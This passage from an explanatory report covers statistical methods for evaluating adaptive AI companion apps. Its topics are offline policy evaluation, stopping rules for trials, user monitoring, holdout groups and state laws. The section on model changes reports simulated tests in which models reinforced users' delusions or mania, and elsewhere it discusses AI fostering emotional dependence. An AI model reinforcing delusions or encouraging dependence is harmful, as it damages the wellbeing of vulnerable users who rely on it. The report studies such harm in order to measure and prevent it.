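All these estimators also need ignorability, which fails if the logs omit something that influenced the system's action and is related to the outcome. For an assistant, this might be a memory that the user has since deleted, a warning from a separate safety filter, or a moderator's decision. The same problem can arise when users choose the model themselves, as they sometimes do. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates it highly. A difference between two models' ratings would then partly reflect differences between their users.

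Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with a replay of each model on stored prompts, can solve this problem. The replay shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how people rate such writing when they have not chosen the model. The comparison is valid without the large log, although the log can make the estimates more precise. The proof covers only single replies from a system that keeps no memory. They state that one of its assumptions generally fails in repeated or adaptive use, because the user's hidden state then affects what the model writes in ways the recorded context does not capture.

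An evaluator who cannot rule out hidden confounding can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the evaluator limits how much influence the unrecorded factors can have and gets a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

One common version works as follows. Let $e$ be the chance of deepening given everything in the logs, and $e_u$ the true chance for people with a hidden trait $u$. The evaluator assumes that the odds for these people differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. The correct weight for the decision then lies in the range

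$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{e} - 1\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{e_u} \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{e} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the companion logs do not show who is isolated. They contain 250 people who had a warm opening followed by deepening, of whom 25 lost 5 points and 225 gained 1.5. With $e = 0.1$ and $\Gamma = 2$, each person's weight for the second decision could be between 5.5 and 19. The weights must still average 10, because the 250 people represent 2,500. In the worst case, the 25 people who lost points have weights of 19 and the others have weights of 9, and the regime's value is 0.13. In the best case, the weights are 5.5 and 10.5, and the value is 0.57. The worst-case value falls to zero when $\Gamma$ is about 2.5.

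Confounding of that strength is quite plausible. In the earlier version of the app that deepened with 80% of isolated users and 20% of others, the odds of deepening for isolated users were 11 times the overall odds. The calculation also leaves out ordinary variation between people. If unrecorded factors give wellbeing scores a standard deviation of 10 points, a $\Gamma$ of 2 gives a range from about −2 to +3, which is too wide to support any decision. Recording more of what predicts wellbeing would narrow the range.

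Hidden factors that change over time are even harder to handle, because the system's earlier actions may have changed them. Saghafian's *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* studies this problem in transplant patients who developed diabetes. It proposes judging each treatment regime under a "cloud" of possible causal models, with a number between 0 and 1 setting how much the worst model counts relative to the best. A safety evaluator would put most of the weight on the worst model, but the result still depends on whether the cloud includes a model close to the truth.

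### A health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied several of these estimators to an assistant with real users. Seven students shared their Apple Health data and discussed it over several days with a coach that ran on Qwen3, an open-weight language model. The coach could search the web, run code to analyse the data, or send reminders by email. The students rated 280 of 350 turns from one to five stars. Ozolcer and Bae sorted the students into four groups using surveys of their health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope).

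The study compared four policies: never use a tool, always use one, follow simple rules, or follow rules adjusted for the user's literacy. The objective score gave 1 point for a successful use of a tool, −1 for a failure and 0 for no tool, plus a small score for qualities such as speed and clarity. Ozolcer and Bae estimated each policy's objective score with self-normalised importance sampling, and its satisfaction score with a doubly robust estimator that also adjusted for missing ratings. A third score combined the two, with satisfaction counting for 60% among users with low literacy and 30% among those with high literacy.

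| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction (standardised) | Literacy-weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

The paper concludes that always using a tool gives the highest average value but harms some users. The average gain appears only in the total, shown in the last column, and results from how the study weighted and combined the components. Always using a tool did worse than never using one on the objective score, and slightly worse on satisfaction. The interval for the total barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation resampled 23 sessions from seven people as if the sessions were independent.

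The comparison between groups is the result most relevant to safety.

| Group | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High literacy, high confidence | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High literacy, low confidence | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low literacy, low confidence | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high confidence | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Each figure is the estimate for always using a tool minus the estimate for never using one. Users with low literacy and high confidence appear to do much worse with tools on both measures. This is plausible because confident people who struggle with health information may dislike unrequested charts and links. But only seven people are split among the four groups, so at least one group has a single member, and the apparent harm could reflect one or two students' bad experiences.

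The group results are also hard to reconcile with the overall ones. For the objective changes to average −0.10, as in the first table, the low-literacy, high-confidence group would have to account for at least 55% of the turns. The average change in satisfaction would then be −0.55 or worse, but the overall change was only −0.03. This mismatch suggests that the estimates are unstable. It is not necessarily an arithmetic error, because self-normalising can change how much each group counts under each policy.

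Nobody had logged the coach's propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from features of the conversation and the user. The estimated probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true chance of using a tool was 10% and the estimate was 26%, the weight would be 3.8 instead of 10. They clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, but the unclipped weights could still be wrong.

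The study also treats each turn as a separate decision, and Ozolcer and Bae say they do not claim to estimate long-term value. A coach that always used tools would change the rest of the conversation, and perhaps whether the student came back. The researchers still conclude that their procedure is stable enough to guide improvements without new trials, which seems too optimistic for a sample of seven. The results are a good reason to run a trial with more users who are confident and have low health literacy, and reporting each group separately is worth copying.

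### Learning a simulator from the logs

Another approach is to use the logs to build a simulation of how the world responds to the system, called a *world model*, and then run the new policy in it. Liu and colleagues built one for language-model agents in four test environments, where the agents answered questions by looking things up, did science experiments in a text-based game, did household tasks in another, and shopped on a mock website.

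The world model turns each observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers. The new agent reads a version of this list and chooses an action. The world model then generates the next observation by starting with random noise and removing it in 50 steps. The history, the action and the kinds of action the agent tends to take guide this process. Other parts of the model predict the score and decide when the episode ends. The evaluator repeats this 32 or 64 times and averages the scores.

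To test it, Liu and colleagues made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real environment and compared the true ranking with each method's estimated ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, averaged 0.82 for the world model. It averaged 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling.

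This is a fairly easy test, since it mostly checks whether an agent does worse as its actions become more random. Most of the correlations use only five data points, and one of the 95% intervals runs from −0.91 to 1. A separate comparison that pooled ten points from two agents gave a correlation of 0.81.

The estimated scores were far from the true ones. In one household test, the real success rate fell from 25% to zero as the actions became random, but the estimate fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. A company deciding whether a policy is safe enough needs to know the level of harm as well as the ranking, and this method would not supply that level. The world model's errors in training did not reliably predict the accuracy of its estimates, so there is no obvious way to spot a bad world model from the logs alone.

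No people took part in these tests. A world model for the companion app would have to predict users, so it would share the weaknesses of simulated users. It would first have to keep the facts that matter when turning text into numbers. Standard systems for doing this can give nearly the same numbers to two observations that differ only by a "not", so Liu and colleagues trained their own. For a companion app, "I have been seeing my friends" and "I have not been seeing my friends" call for very different predictions.

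A user simulator would also have to predict reactions that are rare in the logs. Logs from 10,000 users contain 25 isolated people who had a warm opening followed by deepening, and a model trained on those logs could predict almost everyone else well while getting those 25 wrong. If it also misjudged which users quit, it would simulate further treatment for the wrong people. Small errors accumulate. If each session has a 2% chance of making a simulated user diverge from how the real user would behave, and nothing corrects the divergence, about 70% of simulated users will have diverged after 60 sessions.

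For now, the most sensible way to use a world model is, as Liu and colleagues suggest, to rank many candidate policies offline and run real tests on the few that look best or are hardest to tell apart. A company that ranks them by average score would put a warm opening followed by deepening at the top. It should also rank them by predicted tail risk, and take particular care when testing any policy whose two ranks differ.

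## Setting stopping rules, monitoring users and deciding on release

Simulations and logs can rule out some policies, but a company eventually has to try an adaptive system on real people. Before the trial starts, the evaluator should write down who may get which version, what would end the trial, and what result would justify a release, because someone who has already seen the data can justify almost any answer to these questions.

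### Consent, exclusions and a safe default

Research ethicists generally accept randomising a person between two treatments when informed people honestly disagree about which is better for that person. This condition must be met separately for each kind of user. For most users of the companion app, nobody knows whether deepening the relationship is better than holding back. For isolated users, simulated tests may already have shown which is better. A policy that nobody expects to do more than raise usage does not meet the condition for any user.

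Consent to adaptation should involve more than accepting terms of service, which companies routinely rely on to test product versions but few people read. Participants need to know that the system will remember what they say, may infer things they never said (such as that they are lonely), and may treat them differently as a result. They don't need to know which version they have. Someone who agrees on the first day cannot foresee how attached they will be in week ten, so the evaluator should ask for consent again before each later randomisation. The request should come from a person or by email, because users may find it hard to say no to a companion they have grown fond of.

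It is better to exclude only people in immediate danger from a trial than to exclude everyone who is vulnerable. Others at risk can take part with more frequent surveys, a named person to contact, and a narrower range of versions. Excluding all vulnerable people is the simplest way to protect them, but the trial would then provide little evidence about the people most at risk, who are also a large part of the audience. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the figure was almost half.

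The evaluator also has to define when a participant leaves the assigned version and what they get instead. The trigger might be any mention of suicidal intent, or a large fall in wellbeing in two successive surveys. A California Assembly analysis describes a proposed bill with a very strict default, under which a chatbot could not reply again after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. This prevents further bad replies, but it also cuts the user off during a crisis. The Kenyan HIV trial found that withdrawing a benefit can itself do harm, so a gentler default seems wiser for most cases. The app could keep its memory of ordinary facts, stop deepening the relationship, and offer contact with a human.

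People moved to the default stay in their original group for the analysis, so the trial tests the system together with its withdrawal rule. If the trial moves people to the default after they lose 3 points but the released product does so only after they lose 5, the trial will make the product look safer than it is.

### A stopping rule

Suppose that 1% of similar people would suffer a serious deterioration during the trial whatever app they used. Among 300 users of the adaptive version, the evaluator expects 3 cases. The number of cases $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so

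$$P(X \ge 8) = 1 - \sum_{x=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-3}\,3^x}{x!} \approx 0.012.$$

A rule that stops the trial at 8 cases therefore has about a 1.2% chance of stopping a harmless system. It has a 68% chance of stopping one that triples the rate, but only a 26% chance of stopping one that doubles it.

How well the stopping rule works depends heavily on the background rate. If the true background rate is 2%, a harmless system has a 26% chance of being stopped. A randomised comparison group removes the need to guess this rate, but is less precise. If 300 people on the fixed version had 3 cases and 300 on the adaptive version had 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad for the adaptive version about 11% of the time.

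A single count across all users can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose 30 of the 300 users are isolated, and the adaptive version raises their rate from a background of 4% to 20%. The overall count reaches 8 in only 53% of such trials. A separate rule that stops the trial at 5 cases among isolated users would stop it 74% of the time, and would stop a trial of a harmless system less than 1% of the time.

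A committee independent of the company should see the results by group and make the decision. A stopping rule for harm can reasonably allow more false alarms than a test for benefit, because stopping a harmless trial mostly wastes time and money.

### Looking more than once

Evaluators would check on users before all 300 had finished, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If two versions are equally safe and the evaluator compares them five times, each time at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is about 14%. With twenty evenly spaced comparisons, it is about 25%.

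*Group-sequential boundaries* correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each of a planned number of looks. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, the difference between the groups has to exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last. It suits claims of benefit, which are less urgent. The Pocock boundary is better for detecting harm, because an initial threshold of 4.56 would let a dangerous trial continue.

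An *anytime-valid test* allows a check after every user, with no fixed number of looks. One version compares a tripled rate of 3% with the background rate of 1%. After $x$ cases among $n$ users, the evidence for the higher rate is

$$E = 3^x \left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-x},$$

and the trial stops if $E$ ever reaches 20. Each case multiplies the evidence by 3, and each user without one shrinks it slightly. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so $E$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts.

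| Users so far | Expected cases | Stop at, if this is the only look | Stop at, with the anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The stopping rules in both columns keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The rule that allows looking at the results at any time needs one or two more cases before it stops the trial.

### Interim results in a SMART

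Interim analysis is harder in a SMART, because some participants have not reached the second randomisation and others have not finished. An earlier method used only those who had completed every stage. Manschot, Laber and Davidian (2022), in *Interim Monitoring of Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials Using Partial Information*, developed an estimator that also uses the rest. For two stages, it is equivalent to

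$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[\hat L_{1i} + w_{1i}\left(\hat L_{2i} - \hat L_{1i}\right) + w_{2i}\left(Y_i - \hat L_{2i}\right)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of people enrolled so far. $\hat L_1$ uses facts known at the start to predict a person's outcome under the regime, and $\hat L_2$ updates that prediction at the second decision. Everyone contributes the first prediction, people who have reached the second decision also contribute a correction, and people who have finished contribute their actual outcome.

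The weights account for randomisation and incomplete follow-up. Suppose 1,000 people have joined the companion trial, of whom 600 have reached week four and 300 have finished. Someone with a warm opening who has reached week four gets $w_1$ = 1/(0.5 × 0.6), or 3.3. Someone who then had a rise in use, was assigned to deepening and has finished gets $w_2$ = 1/(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 13.3. Each weight is zero for anyone who has not reached the relevant point in the trial or has departed from the regime by then.

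In simulations, Manschot and colleagues' method kept false positives at the planned rate and needed fewer participants on average than the method based on participants who completed the study. Their estimator assumes that people's characteristics are unrelated to when they enrol, which is doubtful for an app because the first volunteers may be its keenest users. The stopping boundaries also have to reflect the share of information collected so far, which is smaller than the share of participants enrolled.

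Even an efficient estimate of the mean is a poor way to detect harm, because only about four of those 300 finishers would be isolated people who had gone through a warm opening and deepening. The evaluator should count serious events as they happen instead of waiting for 12-week outcomes. If the harm appears in one branch, the committee can close that branch alone. Everyone who later reaches week four after a warm opening then gets the version that holds back, and the trial must record the date when the assignment probabilities changed.

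### What a trial without serious events can rule out

A trial may end with no serious events at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 1,000 users, the limit is 0.3%. Among 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people.

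The limit is higher for small groups and when detection is imperfect. If 100 of the 1,000 users were isolated, up to 3% of isolated users could still be at risk. If the evaluator detects only half of all events, the overall limit doubles to 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 users without an event, and the result would cover only the length of the trial. Most of the evidence about rare harms therefore has to come after release.

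### What companies have published

The most detailed company figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares amount to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

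At a rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including no one affected. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because finding most real cases means accepting some false positives. If the detection system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users and caught 90% of real cases, a measured rate of 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.02%. The number affected over a year is even less certain. If the same people are affected every week, the yearly figure is still 0.07% of users, but if different people are affected each week, it is 3.6%.

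None of these figures shows how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped, because the company published no rates for a comparison group.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, follows some of the same users over time. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, says that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again half a year later. Their average sense of competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only statistically significant fall among four wellbeing measures. Among users aged 18 to 24, it fell three times as much. Wellbeing was related to how deliberately people used AI, but not to how much they used it.

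Evaluators need repeated surveys of the same people, but 72% of this study's original sample is missing from the second survey, and people who were doing badly may have been less likely to answer. The study also had no randomised comparison, so Claude may not have caused the fall in competence.

### Holdout groups after release

A *holdout group* is a random sample of users who keep the old version, or a version without memory, after everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the two groups makes the release a very large trial. With 100 million users, a 1% holdout contains a million people. If 0.07% of them have a serious problem in a given week, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a tenth, such as a rate of 0.078% among everyone else.

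The company should survey a sample of both groups outside the app, including people who have stopped using it. It should also recruit much of the holdout from new users, because taking memory away from existing users would mix the effect of having memory with the effect of losing it. The company needs a date for reviewing the holdout and a rule for ending it early if the new version proves clearly safer.

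Outside researchers can rarely run such checks, because the companies hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data and supplied aggregate results. This lets outsiders choose the question, but tracking decline in individual users would require linked records for each person.

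### Alarms on individual users

Companies also monitor individual users, because a holdout shows whether a policy harms people on average or within a group but does not help a particular person who is getting worse this week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that record signs of serious risk for use in later conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The system doesn't yet cover slower problems such as growing dependence.

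An alarm for dependence could be based on patterns that Sharma and colleagues found to be common in 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance on AI. These included compulsive use, dismissal of other support, and distress at the thought of the AI being unavailable. Some users asked what to do before nearly every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

Serious decline is hard to monitor for because it is rare in any given week. Suppose 0.1% of 100 million users are in serious decline, and a weekly alarm correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 80,000 people who need help and about 1 million who don't, so only 7% of alarms would be correct. Spending five minutes reviewing each alarm would require about 2,200 full-time reviewers. If false alarms fell at random, 41% of healthy users would get at least one within a year.

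Requiring alarms in two successive weeks would raise the share of alarms that are correct to 86% if errors in the two weeks were unrelated. But they will often be related. For example, a novelist who writes about suicide may trigger a false alarm every week. The rule would also miss more people in real trouble and delay help for the rest.

With so many false alarms, the first response must be something a healthy user would barely mind. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents a monitor for malicious users that reads the whole conversation and chooses from graduated responses: doing nothing, asking about the user's intentions, steering the reply or refusing. Training rewards the monitor for preventing harm but penalises it for intervening in innocent conversations. A companion app could likewise start by asking how the user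 is and avoiding deepening the relationship, and involve a human only if the signs persist. But the monitor's low rate of needless refusals may not carry over, because nearly half of the test scenarios were malicious, and an app that looks for one user in a thousand needs a far lower rate of false alarms.

### After a change to the model or memory

When a company changes the model or the memory software, repeating the simulated tests is the fastest way to check the new version. The research organisation Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. Transluce used the same user profiles for every model, which makes the differences easier to attribute to the models. But the conversations averaged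 about 20 messages, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of accumulated memory.

It makes sense to divide possible changes into classes before release. Correcting a spelling mistake in the app needs no new trial. A new model or a new rule for retrieving memories should be tested in simulation, then released to a small random sample of users, then to everyone except the holdout. The stopping rules start again with each new version, because a good record with the old version should not offset new cases of harm.

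### What the law requires

US medical-device law has a formal version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The law covers products intended to diagnose or treat illness, and most makers of companion apps say their products are not intended for that.

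The EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to collect data on their performance throughout their lifetime. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the maker specified them and had them assessed at the outset. General companion apps probably fall outside the high-risk list. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also applies to systems outside that list, but it covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it is unclear how far these include loneliness.

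American states have gone further on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws passed by September required a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. That duty depends on a user's history, so a company cannot meet it by checking each message separately.

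California's first law on companion chatbots (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued. The number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if detection improves, or if the app grows.

The state's second law, known as Adam's Law, protects children. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), starting in July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify not running other evaluations. Memory across conversations must be off by default, though the operator may keep information needed for the child's safety. Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Eichen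 and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

New York followed in October. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) says the state's law restricts twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, including the use of something a child confided earlier.

These laws require warnings, protocols and assessments, but the California texts do not require anyone to measure whether users fare better or worse over time. Most of the new protections also apply only to users under 18, so they do little for isolated adults.

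### Average benefit against concentrated harm

Suppose the evidence matches the companion example, in which a warm opening followed by deepening raises average wellbeing by 0.425 points, while one user in twenty loses 5 points. People disagree about whether a company may release such a product.

Supporters of release can point out that 45,000 of every 100,000 users gain 1.5 points each. Blocking the product would deprive them of that gain, which is a real loss even though nobody will report on it. Medicine accepts treatments with rare but severe side effects on similar grounds. Adults also take risks with alcohol, sport and romance. A rule against any losses would block almost every release.

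Opponents reply that a patient who risks a side effect usually expects to benefit from the same drug, and a doctor explains the odds. Isolated users of the companion app lose 2.5 points on average, so they can expect to be worse off for using it, while other people benefit. A point gained by one user also may not make up for a point lost by another. A California Senate committee analysis of Adam's Law cites incidents in which chatbot users harmed or killed themselves, and small benefits to other users, however many, may not make up for that. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

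Whether a good average justifies release depends largely on whether anyone can predict who will be harmed. If nobody can, every user faces the same gamble, and a good average is a reasonable argument for offering the system to people who know the odds. If isolation predicts the harm, that argument is much weaker, because the company can protect isolated users and keep the benefit for everyone else. In the companion example, protecting them raises the average, so a company that knows this cannot use the average to defend a version without the protection.

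Many companies would release a product if a trial found no statistically significant harm, but a harmful product can easily pass that test if the trial is small. With 25 isolated users in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial has an 86% chance of missing an average loss of 2.5 points. A stricter criterion puts the burden of proof on the company by requiring the trial to show that any average loss among isolated users is smaller than a margin set in advance. If the true loss is zero and the margin is 1 point, the trial needs about 1,240 isolated users in each group for an 80% chance of passing.

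That is expensive, but a company with millions of users can afford it. A company that cannot recruit that many could release the product in stages, limit how many isolated users get the new version at each stage, and expand only while the results stay within the margin. It should also publish the margin and how much weight it gave losses relative to gains, so that outsiders can dispute them.
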